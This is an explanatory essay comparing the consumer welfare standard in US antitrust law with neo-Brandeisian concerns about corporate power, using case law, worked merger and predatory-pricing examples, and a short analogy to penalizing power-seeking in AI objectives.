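# The Consumer Welfare Standard and Broader Conceptions of Harmful Corporate Power

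## What antitrust law is for and why it needs a test of harm

Antitrust law protects competition among businesses. It forbids rival firms to agree on prices, lets the government block some mergers, and limits what a dominant firm may do to keep others out of its market. American courts mostly apply the consumer welfare standard, judging such conduct by whether a restraint on competition leaves consumers, or other trading partners in the affected market, worse off. Over the past decade or so, a movement of lawyers, scholars and officials has argued that this standard is too narrow. These neo-Brandeisians, named after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, want antitrust to limit private power as such, including a large firm's power over politics.

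Both camps want the law to stop corporations from doing harm, but they disagree about what counts as harm. The answer determines which firms an enforcer can sue and what it has to prove.

### The statutes and their enforcers

US antitrust law consists mainly of three federal statutes. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", and Section 2 makes it an offence to monopolize, or try to monopolize, any part of interstate or foreign commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce these laws, explains in its public guide that the Supreme Court long ago read "every" to mean every *unreasonable* restraint. Without that limit, the law would forbid even an ordinary business partnership, which restrains trade in some sense.

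The Clayton Act of 1914 covers mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The word "may" allows the government to act before any harm has occurred. The act also lets private parties sue for three times their losses. The FTC Act, also of 1914, created the Commission and bans "unfair methods of competition", which covers all Sherman Act violations and some conduct that fits none of the older categories.

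The Justice Department and the FTC share civil enforcement, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. It typically reserves them for clear and intentional offences such as price-fixing. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Businesses and individuals seeking damages bring most antitrust suits, according to the FTC.

The balance among these enforcers shifted in 2026. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), reports that the Supreme Court voted 6–3 in June to strike down the rule that a president could remove FTC commissioners only "for cause". The legal news service Law360, in *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, writes that this left the agency as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. The states have also done more on their own, challenging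 the broadcaster Nexstar's purchase of its rival Tegna and Paramount's deal for Warner Bros. Discovery, according to Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026*.

Congress did not define general phrases like "restraint of trade" or "lessen competition", so all of these enforcers, and the judges who hear their cases, have to decide what the phrases mean for a particular contract or merger.

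### Why a rival's loss does not settle the matter

In *Economics or Populism?* (2026), a defence of mainstream antitrust, Cornell law professor Erik Hovenkamp shows that a firm can harm its competitors without harming competition, and vice versa. Firms that compete well regularly take sales from each other. When the warehouse retailer Costco opens in a new town, the local grocers lose sales, but shoppers gain a new option and the grocers must offer better deals to keep their customers.

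Price-fixing, one of the clearest antitrust offences, harms buyers but may injure no competitor. The firms in the cartel earn more, and a rival outside it also gains because it is easier to compete against high prices than low ones.

So the law needs a criterion of harm that does not depend on who lost business to whom, and it also needs sound beliefs about which practices cause that harm. Those beliefs have changed. Chief Justice Edward White described one such change in the *Standard Oil* case of 1911, in which the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of John D. Rockefeller's oil combination. English statutes once punished "engrossing", the buying up of corn, butter or cheese for resale, on the presumption that it would drive up prices. High prices were still unwelcome when Parliament repealed those prohibitions in 1772 and 1844, but it had concluded that such dealers helped trade.

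Courts do not reopen these questions in every case. They treat some practices, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, so the defendant may not offer a justification and the plaintiff need not show what harm followed. Justice Hugo Black defended this approach in *Northern Pacific Railway Co. v. United States* (1958), writing that it gives businesses certainty and spares courts an "incredibly complicated and prolonged economic investigation" into a whole industry. Under the rule of reason, courts decide case by case whether most other restraints are reasonable, and a test of harm matters most in these cases.

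### Size, concentration and market power

Talk of "big business" tends to run together firm size, concentration and market power, and each can occur without the others.

Firm size is how large a company is across all its markets, measured by sales, staff or assets. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of one market's sales. A common measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. It is 1,000 for a market with ten equal firms and 10,000 for a market with a single seller. Market power is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality or wages below it, for some time.

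A supermarket chain may employ several hundred thousand people, but if its branch in a city raises the price of flour, customers can go to any of a dozen other food stores that sell much the same goods. Justice Black used a similar example in 1958. If one of a dozen food stores sold flour only to people who also bought its sugar, he wrote, this would hardly restrain competition in sugar, because shoppers could get their flour elsewhere.

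The only pharmacy in a remote town is the opposite case. It might employ four people and have a tiny share of national sales, yet residents who need a prescription today have nowhere else to go. The owner can therefore charge more or open for fewer hours and lose little trade. The example also shows that measured concentration depends heavily on how the market is defined, since pharmacies might look unconcentrated nationally even though this one has no competitors in its town.

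Concentration and market power often go together, so they are easy to confuse. Two petrol stations facing each other across a road make up a very concentrated market, but if each keeps undercutting the other to win drivers, neither can keep its price high. They might equally match each other's high prices without communicating. The Chicago School, which dominated the early economic approach to antitrust, tended to assume that even a few rivals would compete hard. Economists today generally take the danger of weak competition between a few firms more seriously, and Erik Hovenkamp accepts that such markets are often not very competitive even when the firms act independently. Concentration is therefore a reason to suspect market power, though a stronger one in some industries than in others.

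Concentration can also bring benefits. Television networks and other users of music once faced bargaining with thousands of separate composers and publishers, in an extremely unconcentrated market. Copyright pools combined the rights to their music and sold access to the whole library for a single fee. The broadcaster CBS challenged the arrangement as price-fixing, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to treat it as automatically unlawful. According to Erik Hovenkamp, the pools greatly increased concentration in music licensing but saved an enormous amount of bargaining, which benefited buyers and probably most musicians.

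American law does not punish companies for size alone. *Antitrust Populism* (2026), a post by the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp on the newsletter The Monopoly Problem, collects the Supreme Court's statements of this principle. It adds that aircraft makers are bigger than French restaurants because building aircraft, unlike cooking, gets cheaper at scale. Market power alone is not illegal either. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court held that a monopolist breaks the law only if it has also done something anticompetitive.

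Herbert Hovenkamp also complains that people who attack "corporate power" seldom provide a way to measure it, so the phrase could mean market power, bigness or skill at lobbying. This is a fair criticism of loose usage, but it leaves open whether a careful definition would identify some further kind of power.

### What the early opinions name as the law's aim

Since the statutes are so brief, both camps look to old Supreme Court opinions for their purpose. The passage that defenders of the consumer welfare standard like best, from White's opinion in *Standard Oil*, lists the evils that had turned the English public against monopolies: the monopolist's power to fix the price and limit production, and the danger that quality would deteriorate. In *Antitrust’s Goals for Production* (2026), Herbert Hovenkamp treats this list as the first statement of what lawyers now call consumer welfare, although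 nobody used that term for it until the late 1970s, around the time the legal scholar Robert Bork made it famous.

White's list, however, described old objections to monopolies that the English crown had granted. Earlier in the opinion, when explaining what led Congress to act in 1890, White cited "the vast accumulation of wealth in the hands of corporations and individuals" and a widespread impression that the trusts would use their power "to oppress individuals and injure the public generally". This fear of private power was broader than a fear of high prices. Still, White gives far more attention to price than to oppression, and calls higher prices the principal wrong that people expected from monopoly. A neo-Brandeisian can fairly cite *Standard Oil* as evidence of what worried the public, but would struggle to find in it a rule that makes oppression illegal when it has no effect on trade.

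*Northern Pacific* gives the broader view more support, at least at first reading. Congress had granted the railroad's predecessor about forty million acres to help it build a line from Lake Superior to Puget Sound. By 1949 the railroad had sold most of this land and leased out most of the rest. Many of the contracts required the buyer or tenant to ship whatever the land produced over Northern Pacific's tracks, as long as its rates matched those of competing carriers. This was a tying arrangement, in which a seller supplies one product only to customers who agree to buy a second product from it too, or at least not to buy the second product elsewhere.

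The Supreme Court struck the clauses down. Justice Black, writing for the Court, called the Sherman Act a "comprehensive charter of economic liberty". He wrote that the Act rests on the premise that free competition will yield the lowest prices, the highest quality and the greatest material progress, while also favouring "the preservation of our democratic political and social institutions".

Here Black does include democracy among the reasons for having an antitrust law, but he says that competition helps to sustain it and gives judges no separate instruction to protect it. In the next sentence of the opinion, he sets all these reasons aside, writing that even if the premise is open to question, "the policy unequivocally laid down by the Act is competition".

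Black's decision fits that sentence. Shippers were free to use another railroad whenever it charged less, and the Court did not require proof that any of them had paid too much. It was enough that Northern Pacific had used its power over land to exclude other carriers and that a substantial amount of commerce was involved. On this reasoning, the law protects rivalry itself, and a plaintiff does not have to show in each case that rivalry would lower prices or make politics healthier.

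### Goal, test and proxy

People in this debate use the word "standard" for the law's ultimate goal, the test that decides a case, and the evidence a court accepts. The goal is what the law is meant to achieve, such as cheap and plentiful goods or a society in which no company can dictate to the government. The test is the question a judge has to answer about a particular restraint. The evidence is usually a proxy, typically price or output, that is easier to observe than the quantity that matters.

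Erik Hovenkamp uses the accreditation of American law schools to show that a fall in output is normally good evidence of harm to consumers, but not always. The American Bar Association requires schools to meet a range of conditions before it will accredit them, which limits the supply of legal education. A court that looked only at output would find harm, even though the conditions might improve the teaching. Because output is only a proxy, the court also needs the test itself, which asks whether students are worse off.

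A law's goal can also differ from its test. A firm that simply raises its own price leaves its customers worse off, yet it breaks no antitrust law, because it has not restrained anyone's ability to compete. This would make no sense if the law aimed to maximise consumer welfare. Erik Hovenkamp therefore describes the standard, which he prefers to call a principle, as a diagnostic tool for use once a restraint has been identified and its effect is in doubt. It is "narrow by design". On this account, breaking up the companies of a billionaire who meddles in politics might benefit society, but such meddling should be prevented through campaign finance law and related laws.

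Much of the disagreement comes from confusing these levels. A critic who objects that courts miss a decline in quality because prices have stayed low is criticizing a proxy. A defender can concede the point entirely and keep the test, since worse products leave consumers worse off. A critic who objects that a firm has gained power over legislators while all its customers are better off is criticizing the test itself, and better measures of quality would not answer that objection. A third person might agree that democracy is among the law's goals and still want judges to ask only about consumers, trusting Black's premise that competitive markets support democratic institutions. Whether that trust is justified is partly a factual question about whether economic and political power rise and fall together.

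Even official statements don't clearly separate protecting competition from benefiting consumers. The FTC describes the basic objective of the laws as "to protect the process of competition for the benefit of consumers". Someone who stresses the process will object as soon as a dominant firm shuts out a rival, while someone who stresses the benefit will want to know whether anybody has paid more or is likely to.

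Designers of AI systems face a similar choice if they want an AI power penalty, meaning a term in a system's objective, or a rule it follows, that penalizes the system for gaining power. They must decide whether the penalty should depend on the harm people have suffered or on what the system has become able to do, and then find a measurable proxy for whichever they choose.

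## The consumer welfare standard and what it measures

In its usual modern form, the consumer welfare standard compares consumer surplus in the affected market with and without a restraint. Consumer surplus is what buyers were willing to pay for what they bought, minus what they paid. Erik Hovenkamp gives the example of someone who values a glass of wine at $15, pays $10 and so gains a surplus of $5. Consumer welfare in this sense is the sum of these gains across all buyers in the market. People who value the wine at less than its price don't buy it, so they add nothing to the total.

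This sum depends on quality as well as price. If the wine improves and the price stays the same, buyers' surplus grows because they value the wine more. A higher price reduces the sum because those who keep buying gain less from each glass and others stop buying. Deadweight loss is the value lost when people give up purchases that were worth more to them than the goods cost to make.

Erik Hovenkamp argues that a price rise is an adequate proxy for lost surplus as long as output is likely to fall and quality does not improve. Uber may be an exception. It keeps fares up by setting them for drivers who might otherwise undercut each other. But if fares were much lower, many drivers would quit and riders would struggle to find a car, so riders may be better off paying more.

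Surplus is also only a rough guide to well-being. What people are willing to pay depends partly on how much money they have, so adding up surplus gives more weight to the preferences of the rich. Glick and Bush (2023) add the example of cigarettes in *The Chicago School, the Post-Chicago School, and the New Brandeisian School*, a critique of the standard. A price cut gives smokers more surplus but probably doesn't make their lives better.

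### Different tests under the same name

Robert Bork, who did the most to bring the phrase "consumer welfare" into antitrust, called it "merely another term for the wealth of the nation" in his book *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). He had argued earlier, in *Legislative Intent and the Policy of the Sherman Act* (1966), that Congress wanted courts to pursue "the maximization of wealth or consumer want satisfaction". He concluded that courts should allow agreements that make business more efficient and forbid those that restrict output.

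As Herbert Hovenkamp explains in *Is Antitrust's Consumer Welfare Principle Imperiled?* (2019), Bork's measure of consumer welfare included producers' profits. Economists call the sum of consumer surplus and profit total welfare, and it doesn't change when a dollar moves from a shopper to a shareholder. Bork accepted this partly because he expected competition to pass producers' gains on to consumers in the long run. Hovenkamp replies that many markets with few sellers have resisted new entry while the firms in them kept earning high returns.

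The shared name has caused a lot of confusion. *The tempting of antitrust*, an article on Bork's influence, lists as a leading criticism that he switched from consumer welfare to total welfare without changing the label. *The (False?) Choice* (2013) proposes "purchaser welfare" as a clearer name for a test that counts only the buyers in the affected market. Most people now use "consumer welfare standard" to mean something like this test, under which a firm's extra profit cannot make up for its customers' losses.

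Herbert Hovenkamp's version of the standard focuses on output. He wants markets to produce as much as sustainable competition allows, with correspondingly low prices. In *Restraints on Innovation* (2026), he describes the goals as low prices, maximum sustainable output and no restraints on innovation or quality. He acknowledges that courts mention price most often and have decided relatively few cases about such restraints.

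Another version of the standard covers everyone who trades with the accused firms. Erik Hovenkamp calls the word "consumer" a misnomer because an antitrust case may concern firms as buyers, and courts then look at harm to their suppliers or workers. FTC commissioner Mark Meador takes the same view in his speech *Antitrust for Digital Markets* (2026), which defines consumers as the people "whose business is courted by the alleged monopolist".

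### How the phrase entered the law

The Supreme Court's *Reiter v. Sonotone Corp.* (1979) is the usual citation for the standard, though the case was about who may sue. A woman who had bought a hearing aid sued five manufacturers on behalf of all their American customers, alleging that they had conspired with each other and with their dealers to fix retail prices. The Clayton Act reserves triple damages for people injured in their "business or property". The manufacturers argued that this phrase covered only commercial losses, which would exclude people who bought a hearing aid for their own use. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It reasoned that money is property, so a shopper who pays an illegally inflated price has been injured in her property.

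The manufacturers claimed that Congress had chosen narrow wording to exclude ordinary shoppers. Chief Justice Warren Burger found no sign of this in the debates of 1890. He wrote that they suggest Congress designed the Sherman Act as a "consumer welfare prescription", a phrase he took from *The Antitrust Paradox*, which Bork had published the year before.

The sentence supported a conclusion that Burger had already drawn from the words of the statute, and he did not go on to say how courts should judge a restraint. The opinion also uses Bork's phrase in a way that does not fit his meaning very well. Reiter complained that the manufacturers had overcharged her, but such a transfer does not reduce total welfare, which is what Bork meant by the phrase. Burger wrote in his next sentence that the law's leading sponsors wanted to protect consumers from overcharges.

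Opinions differ on how much this matters. Douglas Ginsburg, in *Bork's "Legislative Intent" and the Courts* (2014), writes that the Court adopted Bork's conclusion in 1979 and that it has been the foundation of antitrust policy since. The Sling's *What Does the Supreme Court Have to Say About Consumer Welfare?* reviews the later decisions and finds that the justices kept repeating the phrase "consumer welfare" without explaining it. Herbert Hovenkamp, who pays less attention to the phrase, counts 28 Supreme Court decisions that name lower prices and higher output together as aims of the law, and some of his examples of such language are more than a century old. This is decent evidence that the Court cared about price and output long before Bork, but it favours the output version of the standard over total welfare.

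It also leaves out *Brown Shoe* (1962), in which the Court studied the history of the merger law that Congress had strengthened in 1950 and concluded that Congress had accepted "occasional higher costs and prices" to keep industries fragmented and preserve small local businesses. The Sling treats this as the Court's one clear account of the purpose of antitrust law. However, the Court was interpreting the Clayton Act's merger provision, whereas Bork was writing about the Sherman Act.

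Bork's reading of the Sherman Act debates is contested. One of his better arguments is that Congress was willing to tolerate a monopoly won purely by superior efficiency. Such a monopoly leaves small rivals and individual citizens just as helpless as any other monopoly does, so Congress cannot have wanted judges to weigh their helplessness. But the Senate debated drafts that its Judiciary Committee then completely rewrote. Bork maintained that the redrafting did not change the policy, while Grandy, in *Original Intent and the Sherman Antitrust Act*, concludes that a consumer welfare standard did not survive the legislative process and that Congress, if anything, focused on the behaviour of producers.

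### One merger under each version

A simple market shows how much the choice of test can matter. Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units people buy. Each unit costs 50 to make and competition keeps the price at 50, so people buy 50 units and the firms earn no profit. Buyers would have paid between 50 and almost 100 for these units, so consumer surplus is the triangle between the demand line and the price, ½ × 50 × 50 = 1,250.

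The firms now merge. Joint production cuts the cost to 40 per unit, but with less competition the price rises to 60 and people buy only 40 units. Consumer surplus falls to ½ × 40 × 40 = 800. The merged firm makes 20 on each of 40 units, a profit of 800. Total welfare rises by 350, from 1,250 to 1,600, while consumers lose 450.

| Version | What it counts | Effect of the merger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
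| Total welfare (Bork) | Consumer surplus plus profit | Up 350 | Allow |
| Consumer surplus | Buyers' gains only | Down 450 | Block |
| Output (Herbert Hovenkamp) | Quantity, and with it price | Down from 50 units to 40 | Block |
| Trading partners (Erik Hovenkamp, Meador) | Gains of buyers, or of suppliers and workers, in the affected market | Buyers lose 450; suppliers may lose too | Block |

The consumer surplus and output versions usually agree, but they can diverge when quality changes. Suppose the merged firm also improves the product in a way that its keenest customers value most, so that demand becomes P = 150 − 2Q. At a price of 70, people still buy only 40 units, but their surplus is ½ × 80 × 40 = 1,600, which is more than they had before the merger. A consumer surplus test would allow this deal, even though it would fail a test that counts units. Herbert Hovenkamp can avoid the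 conflict because he includes quality and innovation in his definition of output. But a court using that definition would have to decide how much extra quality makes up for the ten lost units, and it would need something like consumer surplus to do so.

Under the trading-partner version, it matters why the merged firm's costs fell. So far the example has assumed that the firm uses fewer resources to make each unit. Suppose instead that it uses the same resources but pays its suppliers 10 less per unit. The suppliers then lose at least 400 on the 40 units, consumers lose 450, and the firm still gains 800. Total welfare falls by at least 50, so even Bork's test would block the merger.

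Glick (2024), in the *Temple Law Review*, argues that debates about efficiency often miss this point. Businesses call any saving an efficiency, whether or not it makes society better off. In a working paper, Glick and colleagues add that the usual calculations overstate the benefit of lower costs by ignoring what input suppliers lose. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a company's own figures, but a careful total welfare test can avoid it by counting only savings in real resources.

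### Williamson's trade-off

The economist Oliver Williamson worked out this kind of calculation because he thought courts were wrong to disregard cost savings. In *Brown Shoe*, the Supreme Court had even treated a merger's efficiencies as a possible mark against it, since they could put small rivals at a disadvantage. Williamson (1968), in *Economies as an Antitrust Defense*, proposed weighing the savings against the deadweight loss. A merger raises total welfare if

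cost saving per unit × new output − ½ × price rise × lost output > 0.

In the example, the firm saves 10 on each of the 40 units it still makes, or 400 in all. The deadweight loss on the 10 units it no longer sells is ½ × 10 × 10 = 50, so the net gain is 350. The remaining customers pay 400 more in total, but this doesn't affect the net gain because the firm gains what they lose.

The savings usually exceed the deadweight loss. They apply to every unit that the firm still makes, while the loss comes only from purchases that people give up, which they valued at little more than the cost of production. In the example, a saving of 1.25 per unit, or 2.5% of the original cost, would offset the 20% price rise. Williamson's own figures depend on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 2, a 4% cut in costs offsets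 a 20% price rise, and with an elasticity of 1, a 2% cut is enough. Even a merger to complete monopoly could pass this test. With costs of 40, a monopolist in the example would charge 70 and sell 30 units, and total welfare would be 100 higher than before the merger.

Williamson called this model "naive" and listed many qualifications, including the distribution of income and political goals. He also pointed out that firms can often achieve the same savings later by growing on their own. He calculated that blocking a merger would be better even if its yearly savings were three times its deadweight loss, provided the firms could achieve those savings by themselves within four years. This calculation discounts future gains at 10% a year.

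Herbert Hovenkamp objects that the model starts from perfect competition, whereas most mergers that enforcers challenge occur in markets where prices are already well above cost. If units in the example had cost 30 to make before the merger and 20 after it, 20 of profit would also have been lost on each of the ten units no longer sold. With the same prices and the same saving, total welfare would then rise by 150 instead of 350. A merger can also make it easier for every firm in a market to raise its price, although only the merging firms save money. If the merging firms made 40% of the output, the savings in the original example would fall to 160 and the net gain to 110.

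He also doubts that courts could make the necessary calculation. They would need to know the cost saving, the price increase, the lost output and the shape of the demand curve, and he knows of no American court that has based a judgment on such a calculation. The consumer surplus and output versions require only a forecast of whether price will rise or fall, which can itself be hard. Canadian law is closer to a total welfare test, and he mentions one controversial decision under it.

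American agencies consider efficiencies, but not in the way Williamson proposed. According to a post by Herbert Hovenkamp on merger efficiencies, if the government's evidence indicates a 3% price rise, the firms must show savings large enough to offset the entire increase. The merger in the example would fail this test because the price rises despite the savings. A monopolist in that market would keep the price at 50 only if its production costs fell to zero.

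The dispute between the versions therefore matters less in practice than one would expect from the numbers. Herbert Hovenkamp finds it hard to name even one American case in which the choice of welfare test changed the result. He thinks Bork had far more influence through his views about evidence. Bork assumed most business practices were efficient, without asking firms to prove it, and he doubted nearly every theory of how those practices might cause harm.

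### Erik Hovenkamp's defence

In his 2026 defence of the standard, Erik Hovenkamp tries to separate it from beliefs like Bork's by arguing that it makes no assumptions about how markets work or how well they correct themselves. He is replying to Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, who argued that the focus on consumer welfare had brought oversimplified ideas about markets into the law and biased it against intervention. As an example, she cited Judge Frank Easterbrook's argument that courts should lean towards leniency because markets will eventually wear down a monopoly that a court wrongly tolerates, while a mistaken conviction may stand indefinitely. Erik Hovenkamp also rejects Easterbrook's argument but denies that it follows from the standard. Rival schools of antitrust economics all use consumer welfare as a guide and often reach different conclusions.

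He is logically right, as the merger example shows. Two judges can apply the same standard and reach opposite decisions. A judge who expects a price of 60 to soon attract new firms with equally low costs, pushing the price down to 40, will predict a consumer surplus of 1,800 and approve the merger. A judge who expects the price to stay at 60 will predict a surplus of 800 and block it.

Glick and Bush concede that Easterbrook's assumptions don't necessarily follow from the standard. But they reply that the Chicago School promoted the standard together with an account of markets in which cartels soon collapse and most mergers are efficient, and that courts and agencies adopted both. The first antitrust ruling to adopt consumer welfare as the law's purpose supports them, because it stated the new goal and a more favourable view of the disputed practice in the same sentence. In 1976, three years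 before *Reiter*, the federal appeals court for the western states heard a challenge to limits that the television maker GTE Sylvania had placed on its dealers. Citing Bork's 1966 article, the court said that because Congress wanted to promote consumer welfare, it would not "blindly" condemn a limit on competition between dealers of one brand that might strengthen competition between brands. The Supreme Court also took the lenient approach the following year, in what Glick and Bush call the Chicago School's first significant success there.

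Some of the package was right. Herbert Hovenkamp, who does not admire Bork's economics, agrees that the older rules on how manufacturers could distribute their goods were much too strict. But other parts look wrong in hindsight. Glick and Bush say that doubts about whether cartels could last helped persuade the Supreme Court to demand more proof of conspiracy in *Matsushita* (1986). In the studies they cite, the average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years.

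The two sides agree about much of what has happened since. Erik Hovenkamp says that antitrust law lags behind economics, and Glick and Bush say that newer economic work has had little effect in the courts. Hovenkamp wants judges to apply better economics within the standard, while Glick and Bush want to abandon it. The history makes Hovenkamp's defence less reassuring, though it does not refute the standard. When a case depends on a forecast, the judge's beliefs about markets strongly influence the result, and precedents can preserve those beliefs after economists have given them up. A fixed rule would leave each judge less discretion, but whoever wrote it would also need beliefs about markets.

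Because Erik Hovenkamp sees the standard as a diagnostic tool, he also says that it "is not about maximizing anything". This accurately describes what courts do. A judge in the merger example would ask whether buyers do worse at 60 than at 50, not whether some other arrangement might get them a price of 45. But defenders of the standard have also used the language of maximizing. Bork used it in 1966, and it spread with the rest of the Chicago School's programme. Meador, who also rejects this language, quotes Herbert Hovenkamp as writing in 2020 that the principle should seek the state of affairs "in which output is maximized, consistent with sustainable competition". Erik Hovenkamp's claim is therefore better read as a view about which form of the standard to keep than as a description of everyone who has defended it.

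Glick and Bush argue that Bork deliberately made the standard narrow to push out older goals, such as protecting democracy and small business, and that hostility to broad enforcement drove the whole project. *Brown Shoe* shows that protecting small business, at least, had a place in merger law before the Chicago School's rise. But Bork's motives don't settle whether a narrow test is a good idea. Erik Hovenkamp's case for leaving politics to other laws depends on how well those laws work, not on how the standard reached the courts.

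### The world without the conduct

Every version of the standard needs a baseline. In *Causation and Power in Antitrust Enforcement* (December 2026), the law professor Thomas Nachbar points out that antitrust law prohibits only conduct that harms competition. Enforcers therefore need to know how a particular agreement, practice or transaction changes competition, but they don't have to measure how competitive the market is overall. This is sometimes easy, and Nachbar compares it to knowing, without a precise instrument, that a hole in the bottom of a rain barrel will let out some water.

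The right comparison is between outcomes with the conduct and outcomes without it, which can differ from a comparison of before and after. Suppose that more expensive raw materials would have raised the price in the example to 65 without the merger. If the price after the merger is 60, buyers pay more than last year but are better off than they would have been, with a surplus of 800 instead of 612.5. Suppose instead that, without the merger, a new technology would have cut every firm's costs and lowered the price to 40. A merger that resulted in a price of 60 would then reduce consumer surplus by 1,000 rather than 450.

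Nobody can observe what would have happened without the conduct, and estimating it can be very hard when a dominant firm has shut out a new technology. The appeals court that ruled against Microsoft in 2001 said, in a passage that *Challenging Consummated Mergers Under Section 2* quotes, that neither it nor the plaintiffs could "confidently reconstruct" how a product would have developed if Microsoft had not excluded it. The court therefore rejected Microsoft's demand for direct proof that its anticompetitive conduct was precisely what sustained its monopoly power. Herbert Hovenkamp, in *Antitrust Harm and Causation*, likewise recommends judging harm by likely effects on output, with the required proof depending on who is suing and what remedy they want.

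The comparison also requires an act that can be hypothetically removed, consistent with the rule in *Trinko* that market power alone is not illegal. Courts still look at a market's structure, as Herbert Hovenkamp explains in *Antitrust Structuralism and “No Fault” Monopoly* (2026), but they use it to judge whether a practice could do harm.

In a second hypothetical market with the same demand, one firm has grown to supply every customer without buying or excluding any rival. It makes each unit for 40 and charges 60. Its customers have a surplus of 800, the same as the merged firm's customers. Under the consumer surplus version of the standard, a court would block the merger but would have no reason to act against this firm, because the firm has done nothing that the court could undo to lower the price.

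## Harms that tests based on price and output miss

The consumer welfare standard excludes some harms by design, so better evidence of them would not make them count in a case. These harms include the high prices a firm charges after winning its market fairly and the political influence a firm gains by lobbying.

Other harms fall within the standard, but courts can overlook them if they look mainly at current prices and the quantity sold. Low prices now may lead to high prices later. Quality may fall while the price stays the same, or an agreement may keep a better product off the market. Workers and suppliers may lose money without any change in what shoppers pay. Some of these harms require only better evidence or different rules of proof, though critics often cite them to argue that the standard has failed.

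### Low prices now, high prices later

Predatory pricing means selling at a loss to drive out rivals, then charging more once they are gone. Suppose customers buy 100 units a year whatever the price, and the competitive price is 10. A large firm charges 8 for two years, its rivals close, and it charges 11 for the next five.

| Year | Price | Buyers' gain or loss that year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
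| 1 | 8 | +200 | +200 |
| 2 | 8 | +200 | +400 |
| 3 | 11 | −100 | +300 |
| 4 | 11 | −100 | +200 |
| 5 | 11 | −100 | +100 |
| 6 | 11 | −100 | 0 |
| 7 | 11 | −100 | −100 |

The low prices save buyers 400 and the high ones cost them 500, but a test that stops after year three would show a gain of 300. Even a judge who could foresee all seven prices would have to decide how much weight to give the later years. Buyers end up about 21 worse off at a discount rate of 5% a year, but about 34 better off at 10%, the rate Williamson used when comparing merger savings over time.

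The Supreme Court has made predatory pricing claims hard to win. In *Matsushita* (1986), American television makers accused their Japanese rivals of conspiring for some twenty years to sell at a loss in the United States. The majority found this implausible because the Japanese firms would have had to bear losses for decades with no assurance of earning them back, and American companies still led the market. Firms also compete by cutting prices, so the majority feared that mistaken verdicts would discourage the low prices the law is supposed to encourage.

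*Brooke Group* (1993) turned this scepticism into a rule. The cigarette maker Liggett accused a larger rival, Brown & Williamson, of selling generic cigarettes at a loss to make Liggett raise its own generic prices. A jury awarded Liggett damages of almost $150 million after trebling. The Supreme Court accepted that the jury could have found below-cost pricing, but it ruled for Brown & Williamson. The company had only about 12% of cigarette sales and could not have raised prices without the cooperation of other manufacturers. A plaintiff must now show that the price was below a suitable measure of cost and that the seller had a reasonable prospect of recoupment, which means earning back its losses later through higher prices. Without recoupment, buyers benefit from the low prices without paying higher ones later.

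If the firm in the example has costs of 10 per unit, it loses 400 and later earns an extra 500, so both elements are present. If its costs are 7 per unit, its price of 8 is lawful, even though buyers pay the same seven prices and lose the same 100. The Court accepted this gap because it doubted that judges could police prices above cost without deterring ordinary discounts.

The recoupment requirement therefore doesn't ignore later harm. It makes later harm essential to the case and leaves the plaintiff to forecast it.

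### Khan's argument about Amazon

In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, Lina Khan (2016) criticized judges for treating selling at a loss as irrational unless the seller can recoup the losses, and so dismissing it as unlikely. Amazon seemed to be a counterexample. It lost money in each of its first seven years and in two of the five years before her article, yet investors kept buying the stock, at more than 900 times earnings. A company with such shareholders can put growth ahead of profit for a very long time and need not raise prices soon enough for a court to notice.

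Khan's two main examples of Amazon's growth through sustained losses were bestselling e-books, which it sold below cost, and the online retailer Quidsi, which it eventually bought. She added that online platforms often become infrastructure that their rivals depend on. She wanted enforcers to examine a market's structure and competitive process, because courts typically measured "consumer welfare" through short-term effects on price and output, which would not reveal the danger.

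Khan's argument about predatory pricing works well against the assumption that long losses are irrational, but less well against the consumer welfare standard. If investors subsidise low prices forever, shoppers gain. Shoppers lose only if they eventually face higher prices or worse products than competition would have given them, and that loss counts under the standard whenever it occurs. A firm might also recover its losses on a different product or through fees charged to sellers. A court that looked only at the discounted product would miss this, but it could look further while still asking whether consumers were harmed. Predatory pricing therefore supports the first of two claims that Khan distinguishes, that price and output do not capture every threat to consumer welfare. The second is that antitrust law should serve interests besides consumer welfare.

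Amazon's later profits also don't show whether it raised prices in the markets where it once took losses. Khan acknowledged that the company had begun to report profits regularly, partly because of its cloud computing business.

Herbert Hovenkamp replies in *The Oldest Antitrust Attacks on Low Prices* (2026) that people have warned for more than a century that low prices are a trick, but most of the time the prices stayed low. The journalist Ida Tarbell accused Standard Oil of cutting prices until a competitor gave up and then raising them again. Hovenkamp agrees that the company cut prices this way, but says that it never raised them afterwards and that petrol prices rose only after the government broke it up in 1911. In the 1930s, politicians predicted that chain grocers would ruin independent shops and then exploit their customers. The largest chain, A&P, peaked at about 12% of the market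 and went through liquidation in 2015, and grocery margins remain among the lowest in American retailing.

This record is a good reason not to presume that a low price is predatory, but it is weaker evidence that dominance did no harm. A price can stay low by past standards and still be higher than it would have been under competition, particularly when costs are falling. The price rise after 1911 also coincided with rapid growth in the number of cars, so the break-up may not have caused it.

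Hovenkamp is more persuasive about the harm loose rules do. In *Utah Pie* (1967), three national bakers cut their prices in Salt Lake City, where a local firm had about two thirds of frozen pie sales. The local firm's share fell to 34%, then recovered to about 45%, and it stayed profitable throughout. The Supreme Court found a violation even though buyers had gained lower prices and several viable sellers.

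Tests based on price and output would capture later harm if they used better evidence and a longer time horizon, at least where that harm can be credibly forecast. For other cases, lawmakers might drop the requirement to show that a dominant firm selling below cost is likely to recoup its losses. This would change who bears the risk of error while keeping harm to buyers as the test.

### Where the case against Amazon stands

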